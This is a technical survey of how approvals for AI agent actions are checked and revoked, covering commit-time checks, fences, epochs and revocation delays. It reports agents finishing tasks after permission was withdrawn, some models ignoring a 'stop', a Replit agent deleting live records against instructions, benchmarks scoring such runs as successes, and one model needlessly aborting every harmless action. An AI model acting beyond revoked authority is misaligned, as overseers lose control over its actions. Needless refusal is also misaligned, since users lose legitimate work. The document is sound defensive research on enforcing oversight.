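### Commit-time authorization

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, turned this kind of check into a formal rule called commit-time authorization. The rule permits an action only if at least one complete justification for it is valid at the commit point:

CTA(x, C) ≡ ∃J ∈ C such that Valid(x, J)

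Here x is the current state of the system together with the exact action, and C is the set of justifications on offer. A justification J has up to five parts:

- a grant that is still in force and covers the whole action
- the premises, which are the facts the grant depends on, all still current
- any dependencies, such as a test run that had to finish first
- a binding that shows the request is the action the grant covers
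- eligibility, meaning that nobody has cancelled or replaced the line of work making the request

All the parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose someone approves a change to version 7 of a ticket. The ticket then changes to version 8, and someone approves the change again for that version but later withdraws the second approval. A program that checks each part separately would find a live grant (from the first approval) and a current version (from the second), and would allow the change even though no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's rule rejects this combination. The Lean proof checker verified that the rule holds for every action, provided that all actions pass through the check, that the check and the write happen as one atomic step, and that the services supplying the facts report them accurately.

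An action needs only one valid justification, so if two people approve a deployment and one withdraws, the other's approval still counts. That is reasonable if the person who withdrew only dropped their support, but not if they typed "stop" to forbid the deployment. A harness that uses this rule should record prohibitions separately and require, as one of the premises, that none is in force.

To see how approvals fail in practice, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for problems that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code had already fixed. In five, an approval still applied after something relevant had changed. OpenClaw, for example, would run an approved script after someone had rewritten it. In the other twelve, the approval never covered what the product did, even if nothing changed. One version of Claude Code could install a plugin from a branch with the same name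 as the exact revision the user had approved. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they do not show how common such faults are across products. Better timing alone would leave many of these faults in place, because the check would still compare the wrong things.

### Informing the model and enforcing outside it

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice that they have lost permission. Five models carried out 18 tasks on local services and were told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The model received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to check the status. The table shows how often the agent completed the task without authorization when nothing outside the model enforced the rule.

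| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's interface refused some of its requests as possible cyber misuse.

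The first column partly reflects changes that the model could not have discovered. But the agents could have discovered 14 of the 36 changes with the ordinary reading tools, and they still completed 8 to 13 of those tasks without authorization (6 of 11 for Fable). The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

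A timely notice worked very well for the three strongest models, but the notice often reached Qwen too late. In 12 of its 15 unauthorized completions, Qwen had already sent the final write together with the preparatory step.

A simpler test gave the models an explicit flag that a record was invalid and had them choose between committing and aborting. Qwen committed 207 of 215 flagged actions. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only 4, but it also aborted all 54 harmless ones, citing a need to check again, which the test did not allow. Warnings can therefore make a model safer but also too cautious.

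A more realistic experiment used OpenHands, a toolkit for programming agents. The agents had to fix two old bugs in a Python library, run the tests and publish the result. The experiment silently revoked permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. When the publishing service checked only the state of the code, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs, and their code passed the tests. When the service also checked the permission at the commit point, it refused every attempt to publish to production. In 11 of 12 runs, the agent then published to a staging server, for which it had separate approval and which its instructions named as the fallback; in the twelfth, it stopped. None of the three models had checked the permission's status before its first attempt. Qwen and Gemma seldom got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little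 evidence about revocation.

LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, has an approval component that shows the user the state of a record when the model requests a change, waits for an answer, and then runs the approved call without checking again. The model gets no turn between the approval and the change, so better information for the model could not have helped. Santos-Grueiro altered the approval or the record during the wait. In the 23 runs that reached this point, unmodified LangChain carried out all 28 writes without authorization. An adapter that checked each call before running it refused all 28 in matching runs. After these refusals, the four larger models always read the current state before doing anything else, and they went on to make 19 authorized writes and no unauthorized ones.

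Enforcement was bound to score perfectly, because the service applied the same rule that the experiment used to judge the result. The scores show that the method fits into existing software, but not that a developer will list every relevant fact. More informative is the evidence about the models, which shows that a notice reduces bad attempts and lets the agent change its plan early, provided it arrives before the model's last decision. Enforcement also covers changes that arrive after that decision, and the agent learns of them from the refusal.

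The UT Austin slides describe a July 2025 incident in which instructions alone failed to stop an agent. The agent, on the programming platform Replit, deleted live records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The user had repeatedly told it not to change anything, but its credential still worked on the live database.

Task scores can hide such failures. In three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro revoked permission just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models completed every task anyway, and the benchmark gave them full marks because it checks only the final database. Developers testing agents should therefore record whether each action had permission, separately from whether the task succeeded.

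### An approval that nobody revoked

A dispatcher, the component that carries out approved tool calls, can check permission at the last moment and still do damage if it leaves out a relevant fact. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, demonstrated this with DSH, a system that manages approvals for several agent sessions:

1. Session 1 reads a file and queues a change to it for approval.
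2. Session 2 gets approval for its own change and saves a newer revision of the file.
3. The user approves session 1's change.
4. The dispatcher checks the identity, the file path, the type of operation and the version of the permission. All are valid, so it writes session 1's change over session 2's newer work.

Nobody had revoked session 1's approval, so a check for revocations would have found nothing wrong. The dispatcher never compared the file's current revision with the one session 1 had read. It did withhold changes that the user had cancelled or rejected, so a developer who tested only those cases would have thought it safe.

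The overwrite occurred in the one live run that released an outdated approval. Zhang and colleagues then ran 300 scripted cases. The original dispatcher carried out all 160 changes whose approval was outdated. A dispatcher that also compared revisions blocked those 160 and still carried out the other 140, whose approvals matched the current revision. As with the LangChain adapter, the rule guarantees this result, and the cases do not show how often agents overwrite each other's work in practice.

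An expiry time on approvals cannot replace comparing revisions. A short limit rejects approvals from users who read carefully, and a long one leaves time for another session to edit the file. The comparison also has to be part of the write operation, or another session can save a change after the comparison and before the write.

### When a version check refuses too much

Many changes are irrelevant to an approval. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, the rule tied each approval to the version of the whole record, so a change to a field the agent had never read caused three or four refusals per model. If every refusal leads to another approval request, users may start approving without reading.

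Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. In one example, an agent is about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. Either an audit note or a failed validation would raise the record's version from 17 to 18, but only the failed validation would make the promotion unsafe.

One study defines a check, or guard, as precise if it allows no action that a change has made unsafe and blocks no action that is still safe. It tested several guards on 16 operations in a PostgreSQL database, with changes timed to fall between the agent's read and its write.

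| Guard | Unsafe writes, share of all cases | Safe actions blocked after a harmless change | Safe completions, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check followed by a separate write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Counter that rises with any change in the system | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version of the record | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Conditions for the action, such as "validation passed" | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

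The last three guards ran as part of the write itself. The second guard checked before the write, and it was no better than having no guard because the experiment placed every change between its check and its write. With randomly timed changes, its rate of unsafe writes was at most 0.2%. The 80% figure also depends on the mix of harmless changes that Zheng and colleagues chose, and a system with fewer changes would produce fewer needless refusals.

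Checking conditions is the best method only if the developer has thought of all of them. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval or a file that another job had started to use. The condition guard let through all five. The version guard stopped the three that altered the record itself but missed the two that altered other tables. To catch the newly used file, the deletion and the operation that added the job's reference both had to lock the same record first. Otherwise, a job could add its reference at the same moment as the deletion, even if the deletion checked the other table.

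For permissions, a combination of checks seems best. The system should check revocation, expiry and the exact content every time. It can express well-understood facts as conditions and compare versions for the rest. In the deployment example, a third test run that also passes would change the version of the test report but give no reason to ask the user again. The condition "the latest test run of this code passed" avoids that extra question. If the user said, "Fine, ignore those three", the condition has to be that no other test fails. For a rare and serious action, an unnecessary question does little harm, so a strict version check is reasonable.

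Like Zanzibar's tokens, the version number has to come from the software, not the model. Models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had read, and the check passed if another change had brought the record to that number. When three small models wrote the version numbers, 4.9% of all decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the software recorded them.

The information in a refusal also affects how often models retry a blocked action. When no retry could safely succeed, four small models still tried the same action again in 48% of cases if they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the record. With the current record, the rate was 27%. It fell to 5% when the message also stated that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition and its current value. The guard blocks these retries anyway,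 but a clear reason reduces model calls and repeated questions to the user.

### Systems that offer no atomic check

The procedure so far assumes that one system can check the approval and apply the action in a single step, but often one service holds the approvals and another carries out the action. Reading from both services just before the write leaves a gap in which the approval can be revoked. Zheng and colleagues tested a separate authorization check and found that it led to unsafe writes in 9.1% of cases when they placed revocations in that gap, and in at most 0.5% when changes came at random times.

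Santos-Grueiro closes the gap with a reservation: after checking the grant, the approval service issues a single-use, short-lived permit for the exact action and version. The service that performs the write uses up the permit in the same atomic step. However, a "stop" does not cancel a permit already issued, so the action can still go ahead until the permit expires. The delay is at most τ + 2ε, where τ is the permit's lifetime and ε is the largest error in either service's clock.

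This delay can be short. With 16 processes working on separate targets in the cloud, about 96% of actions finished within a permit lifetime of 100 milliseconds, and nearly all finished within 300 milliseconds. A complete check and write typically took about 50 milliseconds. The harness should wait until every permit has expired before telling the user that the "stop" has taken effect.

Many outside services have no support for permits. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, argue that such services should change to suit agents, which send many requests and often need to cancel or repeat them. Some of the features they ask for already exist in places, and a harness can use them where it finds them:

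- A conditional write takes effect only if the data is still in the state the agent read. This protects against outdated facts but not against a revoked approval, unless the service can see the approval.
- A tentative write, such as a held booking, takes effect only after a separate confirmation. The harness can check permission again before confirming, and the hold should expire by itself if no confirmation comes.
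- An idempotency key is an identifier that lets the service recognize a repeated request, so that a retry after a lost reply does not send a second payment.
- A compensating action, such as a refund, reverses the effect afterwards. Other people may already have seen or acted on the original.

The design in *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) records a reservation before it sends a request to an outside service, and every retry uses the same key and content. If the service cannot confirm whether the action happened, the design leaves it pending, possibly forever, which is inconvenient but safer than guessing. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes MasuGate, a system that can set aside part of a budget while a purchase waits for approval, so that another agent cannot spend the money.

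Web pages are harder still, because browsers have no standard way to freeze a page while an agent checks it and clicks. Jiang and colleagues' software recorded every relevant change to the page during planning and canceled the click if it found any. For one of the agents, this prevented all errors in 14 tasks, each run ten times. A warning in the model's instructions made no measurable difference. The page could still change in the roughly 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click. The method can also interrupt the agent needlessly, because it reacts to harmless changes such as a new advertisement. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers should let an agent attach a condition to a click and carry out the click only if the condition still holds.

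Until services offer such features, a harness can at least hold the only credentials and pass every request and every "stop" through one queue. The sender usually cannot take back an email, so it is probably safest to have the agent save a draft and let the user press "send".

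## Withdrawing permission from work already under way

A check at the commit point blocks an action only if the action reaches that check after the user has said "stop". By then, the agent may have passed much of its work to other components. Suppose the programmer approves a gradual deployment of version 4 to ten servers. The agent queues ten deploy jobs, gives a subagent a temporary credential to repair failed servers, and schedules a final step for 18:00. After the third server is updated, the programmer types "stop". Some models in Munirathinam's tests did not obey such an instruction. Even if the model does obey and the harness shuts the agent down, the queue still holds seven jobs, the subagent still has its credential, and the scheduler will start the final step at 18:00.

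### What a confirmation proves

After a stop, the harness usually receives some confirmation that it could show the user. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) explain how little each kind of confirmation proves. The table applies their comparison to the ten servers.

| Confirmation | What it proves | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation receipt | A system has received the request to cancel | The queue's workers carry out the remaining jobs |
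| Process exit | One program has ended | The scheduler starts the final step at 18:00 |
| Token revocation | The issuer no longer accepts one particular credential | The subagent uses another credential derived from it, or a server finishes a job it accepted earlier |

Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, a server acknowledges a request to cancel a task but doesn't have to stop the work. This is reasonable, because remote work may already be past the point where anyone can stop it. But a harness that displays the acknowledgement as "Stopped" misleads the user.

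Cancellation can also fail on the agent's own computer. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used toolkits for building agents. In all five Python toolkits, a tool running on a separate thread completed its action after the toolkit had reported the run as cancelled. Khan also tested the tool as an asynchronous function, which Python can interrupt, in three of these toolkits, and cancellation worked in all three. In LangGraph.js, the JavaScript toolkit, even an asynchronous tool completed its action. A user who presses "stop" cannot tell which way the developer wrote the tool.

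Approval pauses had a similar problem in all five toolkits that can ask for approval before an action. The pause held up only its own branch of the work, so an action on a parallel branch went ahead while the user was deciding. With live models and tasks chosen to provoke the problem, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It is probably much rarer in normal use, because models mostly took consequential steps one at a time on ordinary customer-service tasks.

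Khan's remedy is a separate program, called a fence, that every action has to pass through. Once the user cancels a run, the fence rejects all further actions from that run. It blocked every violation Khan had measured and added about a millisecond per write, but it cannot block actions that bypass it.

A fence also has to stand late enough on the route. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, delayed requests in three common systems after they had passed their permission check, then withdrew the permission or cleared the queue:

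- In Kafka, which stores streams of messages on several servers, every server had applied the revocation, but the delayed request still wrote its message in all 10 trials.
- In Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers, the delayed request still saved its change in all 30 trials.
- In NATS, a messaging system, the queue reported no stored or pending messages, but a program that had already picked one up still acted on it in all 30 trials.

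Santos-Grueiro arranged the delays, so these trials show that late effects can happen but not how often they do. The repair for Kafka blocks new uses of the revoked permission, waits for requests that have already passed the check to finish, and only then reports the revocation as complete. An old request can still write its message during the wait, but not after the report. Unrelated requests continue throughout.

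A revocation may not even reach the place that should enforce it. Large systems often put tools behind many gateways, each with its own copy of the permissions. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The issuer's system queues a message about it.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver stores it.
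5. Every gateway refuses the old permission and confirms this.
6. No forbidden call takes effect during a set observation period.

The researchers tested this with eight gateways and two receivers, each responsible for four gateways, and cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every revocation, but its gateways let through 112 of 225 test calls, and all 112 took effect. All 30 repetitions gave this result, as did 30 more on a second set of machines. The proportion depends only on how many calls the researchers had assigned to the cut-off gateways. In another test, working gateways refused all 31 calls that a live agent made after the revocation. With the link cut, 344 calls went through, and 145 of them changed files or a database.

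The first four stages look the same whether every gateway has received the withdrawal or one has missed it, so a harness cannot detect a missed withdrawal from its receipts. It needs confirmation from the gateways and, ideally, from the systems that the calls would have changed.

### How many actions can slip through

In *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (March 2026), Parakhin compares revocation to cache coherence in chip design. Each core of a processor keeps copies of data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When one core changes a value, the other cores' copies become outdated, and cache coherence rules deal with this. A credential is likewise a copy of a permission that was valid when the issuer created it, and a revocation is a change that has to reach every copy.

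Parakhin matches the four states of a cached value in a common coherence protocol to states of a credential. Modified corresponds to a credential whose holder can delegate it, exclusive to one with a single holder, shared to one that several agents hold, and invalid to one that the issuer has revoked. Chips also need in-between states for a copy that should become invalid but has not yet confirmed the change. An agent's unauthorized actions happen in the equivalent interval for a credential, so an analysis that treats revocation as instantaneous misses them.

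The number of possible unauthorized operations depends on how the credential ends. In the main simulation, the agent's speed v was 100 operations per tick (the simulation's unit of time), a message took 5 ticks to arrive, and the issuer revoked the credential at the start.

| How the credential ends | Upper bound | Bound in this case | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager revocation: the issuer immediately notifies every holder | v × network delay | 100 × 5 = 500 | 500 |
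| Lease: the credential expires after a fixed lifetime | v × lifetime | 100 × 60 = 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Periodic check: the holder asks the issuer at intervals | v × (network delay + interval) | 100 × (5 + 23) = 2,800 | 2,400 |
| Operation limit: the credential is good for n operations | n | 50 | 50 |

Parakhin reports an exact match for the periodic check too, but gets it by using a delay of 1 tick in the formula instead of 5.

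The last bound holds because an agent that has used k of its n operations when the issuer revokes the credential has n − k left, which is at most n. It then has to ask for a new credential, and the issuer refuses. A faster agent reaches the limit sooner but cannot exceed it. The bound applies to each credential separately, so ten subagents with their own credentials could perform up to 10n operations between them. Gateways that accept the same credential also have to share a single count. If eight gateways each count separately, the true limit is 8n.

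Limiting the number of operations doesn't limit how long an agent can use a revoked credential. If the credential has 50 operations left, an agent that performs one an hour could keep using it for two days. Giving the credential a lifetime as well limits that time, and it caps the number of unauthorized operations at the smaller of n, the operation limit, and v × lifetime, where v is the agent's rate of operations.

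The ranking of the methods also changes with the scenario. In a simulated bank with slower agents, eager revocation let through about 15 operations, leases 30, operation limits 32 and periodic checks 35. In a third scenario, where the system revoked credentials after detecting odd behaviour, periodic checks did best with about 11, against 16 for operation limits and 108 for eager revocation.

The simulation is weak evidence about real systems. In the main scenario, the agent's speed and all the delays were fixed, so the results had to match the formulas, and the match mostly confirms that Parakhin programmed the rules correctly. No scenario had more than ten agents or a broken network. If a link is cut, as in Liu and colleagues' test, the network delay has no upper limit, and neither does the bound for eager revocation. A lease or an operation limit still takes effect, because neither depends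 on a message arriving.

The simulation also counts every operation equally. Fifty more file reads may be harmless, but one more deployment may be what the user wanted to prevent, so serious actions still need a check each time. A single permitted operation can also schedule a job that runs every night for a year, and revoking the credential that created the job may not stop it.

### Root-scoped quiescence

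Zhu and Wang's protocol, from September 2026, is meant to establish that a withdrawn permission can no longer cause anything new, a property they call root-scoped quiescence. A root is an original source of authority, such as the programmer's approval. The property applies to one root at a time, so the rest of the system can keep working.

One example is a shared worker program with two independent sources of authority, A and B. Under A, the agent has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside service. Someone then withdraws A. The harness receives a cancellation receipt, revokes the token and detects that the agent's process has exited, but the worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a real action. Shutting down the worker would also stop B's legitimate work. Leaving it running could let A's job finish, because the worker still has the permission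 B gave it for other work.

The protocol relies on epochs. An epoch is a version number for authority that rises at each revocation, so that any system can recognize an older grant. If A is in epoch 7, the protocol works as follows:

1. **Advance the epoch.** A central record moves A to epoch 8 in one step that survives a crash. Nobody can issue or delegate authority under epoch 7 any more. The same step fixes the list of systems to check and of messages still in transit.
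2. **Fence each system that can accept an effect.** The server, the queue and the outside service each start to refuse work under A's epoch 7. The fences go up at different times, so a system may accept an old request after step 1 but before its own fence. It has to issue a receipt for each of these.
3. **Deal with the remaining work.** Each job under epoch 7 must end or move to another source of authority. If B alone is enough to permit a job, the system makes a new permission decision under B, for exactly the same operation. If the job needs both A and B, it cannot continue.
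4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message has its own ID, and the protocol matches each one sent to a record that the recipient accepted it, a fence refused it or it expired. Two systems can both truthfully report that they have no work left while a message is travelling between them, which is the problem that consistent cuts address.
5. **Give a verdict.** The answer is "quiescent" if everything is accounted for, "not quiescent" if there is a known way for old work to take effect, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. Waiting longer never turns a missing answer into "quiescent".

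In the deployment example, an unfenced queue with seven jobs would make the verdict "not quiescent". If the queue's operator didn't respond, the verdict would be "indeterminate", and the harness should tell the user that it cannot confirm the stop. A "quiescent" verdict would not mean that anything had been undone, since version 4 would still be on the first three servers.

Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases, and all 17 had the expected outcome. The most useful cases gave a worker the same job and varied only the response to the stop. The late action went through in both cases with only a cancellation receipt, and in the one case that advanced the epoch without a fence. The system refused the action in both cases with a new epoch and a fence, and it still did so after a restart and when a second process had loaded the old records. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected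 44 of 44 doctored records. The tests ran on a local system with harmless stand-ins for real actions, so they support the protocol's logic but not its use with any particular outside service.

The proof that the protocol never wrongly reports "quiescent" assumes, among other things, that its register lists every path by which the old authority could cause an effect. This assumption is hard to meet for agents, since one that can run commands might have copied a credential into a script or set up a timer on another machine. The protocol reports "indeterminate" when a registered service gives no information, which at least warns the user, but it could report "quiescent" while an unregistered timer is still running. The harness can reduce this risk by holding the only credentials and creating all scheduled jobs itself.

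### Discarding output from an abandoned run

The model's own output can also arrive too late. When a user changes the plan, the harness normally aborts the old request and sends a new one, but text from the old request may already be waiting in a queue. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes RETIRE, a change to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. RETIRE gives each attempt at a task a version number and allows only the current version to publish output.

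When the harness replaces a run, RETIRE first makes the new version current. From then on, the server discards any output from the old version, even text that was ready for delivery. The server then stops the old computation at the next safe point and works out how much of it the new version can reuse, since both usually begin with the same text. The new version continues from the end of the reusable part, and the server frees the old run's memory in the background.

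In 18 trials with ordinary vLLM, a total of 170 tokens from the old run reached the application after the switch, while none did with RETIRE. In a test where the user interrupted the model while it was processing a long prompt, the new run produced its first token after 951 milliseconds instead of 1,127. The median time saved was 17% compared with aborting and starting from scratch. RETIRE was no faster when ordinary vLLM still had all the reusable work in memory.

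The gap was largest when interruptions came in quick succession. The researchers replayed the timing of 24 interruptions with an artificial prompt. Those interruptions came from the busiest two minutes in a month of a coding agent's records.

| | Ordinary abort | RETIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens delivered from abandoned runs | 40,499 | 0 |
| Final runs that produced output | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Useful tokens per second | 9.8 | 54.0 |

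When nobody interrupted, RETIRE slowed text generation by about 1%.

If the programmer types "stop" while the model is writing a deploy call, the harness can retire that version and will never receive a complete call to run. Once the harness has sent the call to the deployment server, RETIRE can't stop it, because RETIRE leaves outside actions to the agent's own software. Those actions need a fence at the deployment server.

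A harness should still keep tool results that arrive from an abandoned run, mark them as coming from that run, and prevent them from triggering further steps. If a deployment from the abandoned run succeeds after the switch and the harness discards the report, neither the agent nor the user will know that version 4 is in service.

### Waiting, checking and stopping valid work

Each method of revocation has its own costs:

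| Method | Waiting | Repeated checks | Valid work stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager revocation | Until every gateway confirms, which may be never if one is offline | None between revocations | Little, if it names the right credential |
| Lease | Up to the credential's lifetime | One renewal per lifetime | Everything, if the issuer is unreachable when the lease ends |
| Operation limit | Until the agent has used its remaining operations | One renewal per n operations | Everything, if the issuer is unreachable when the operations run out |
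| Epochs and fences | Until every system has a fence and has accounted for earlier work | One comparison of epochs per action | Work that has no other source of authority |

The overhead of renewals is easy to adjust. Parakhin estimates that a limit of 50 operations adds about 2% to the work and a limit of 10 adds about 10%. Even 10% may be hard to notice in an agent that spends seconds on each model call.

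Making revocations more reliable takes extra messages. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gateways, with an operator blocking news of a revocation from reaching a fifth of them. When the gateways periodically read a shared log of revocations, each let through about 51 forbidden calls on average. Sending them the revocation directly, with a second route for those that missed it, reduced this to 0.9 and took about 8 messages per gateway. When the operator blocked the news to half of the gateways, direct sending let through only 1.7 forbidden calls per gateway but needed 9.5 messages per gateway, more than the limit the researchers had set in advance.

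Most of the wait in the last row of the table is spent confirming that nothing has got past the fences, since each fence takes effect as soon as it is installed. The harness can therefore refuse new tool calls immediately, ask each system to install its fence, and show "Stopping" with a list of the systems that have not yet confirmed.

Stopping valid work is often the easiest drawback to accept, because it is usually reversible. If a faulty version is spreading to more servers every minute, it makes sense to pause the shared worker completely, including the colleague's jobs, and let those jobs resume once the system confirms that the colleague's permission covers them. A narrower stop is better when a full pause could do harm, for example by interrupting a database change halfway and leaving the data unusable.
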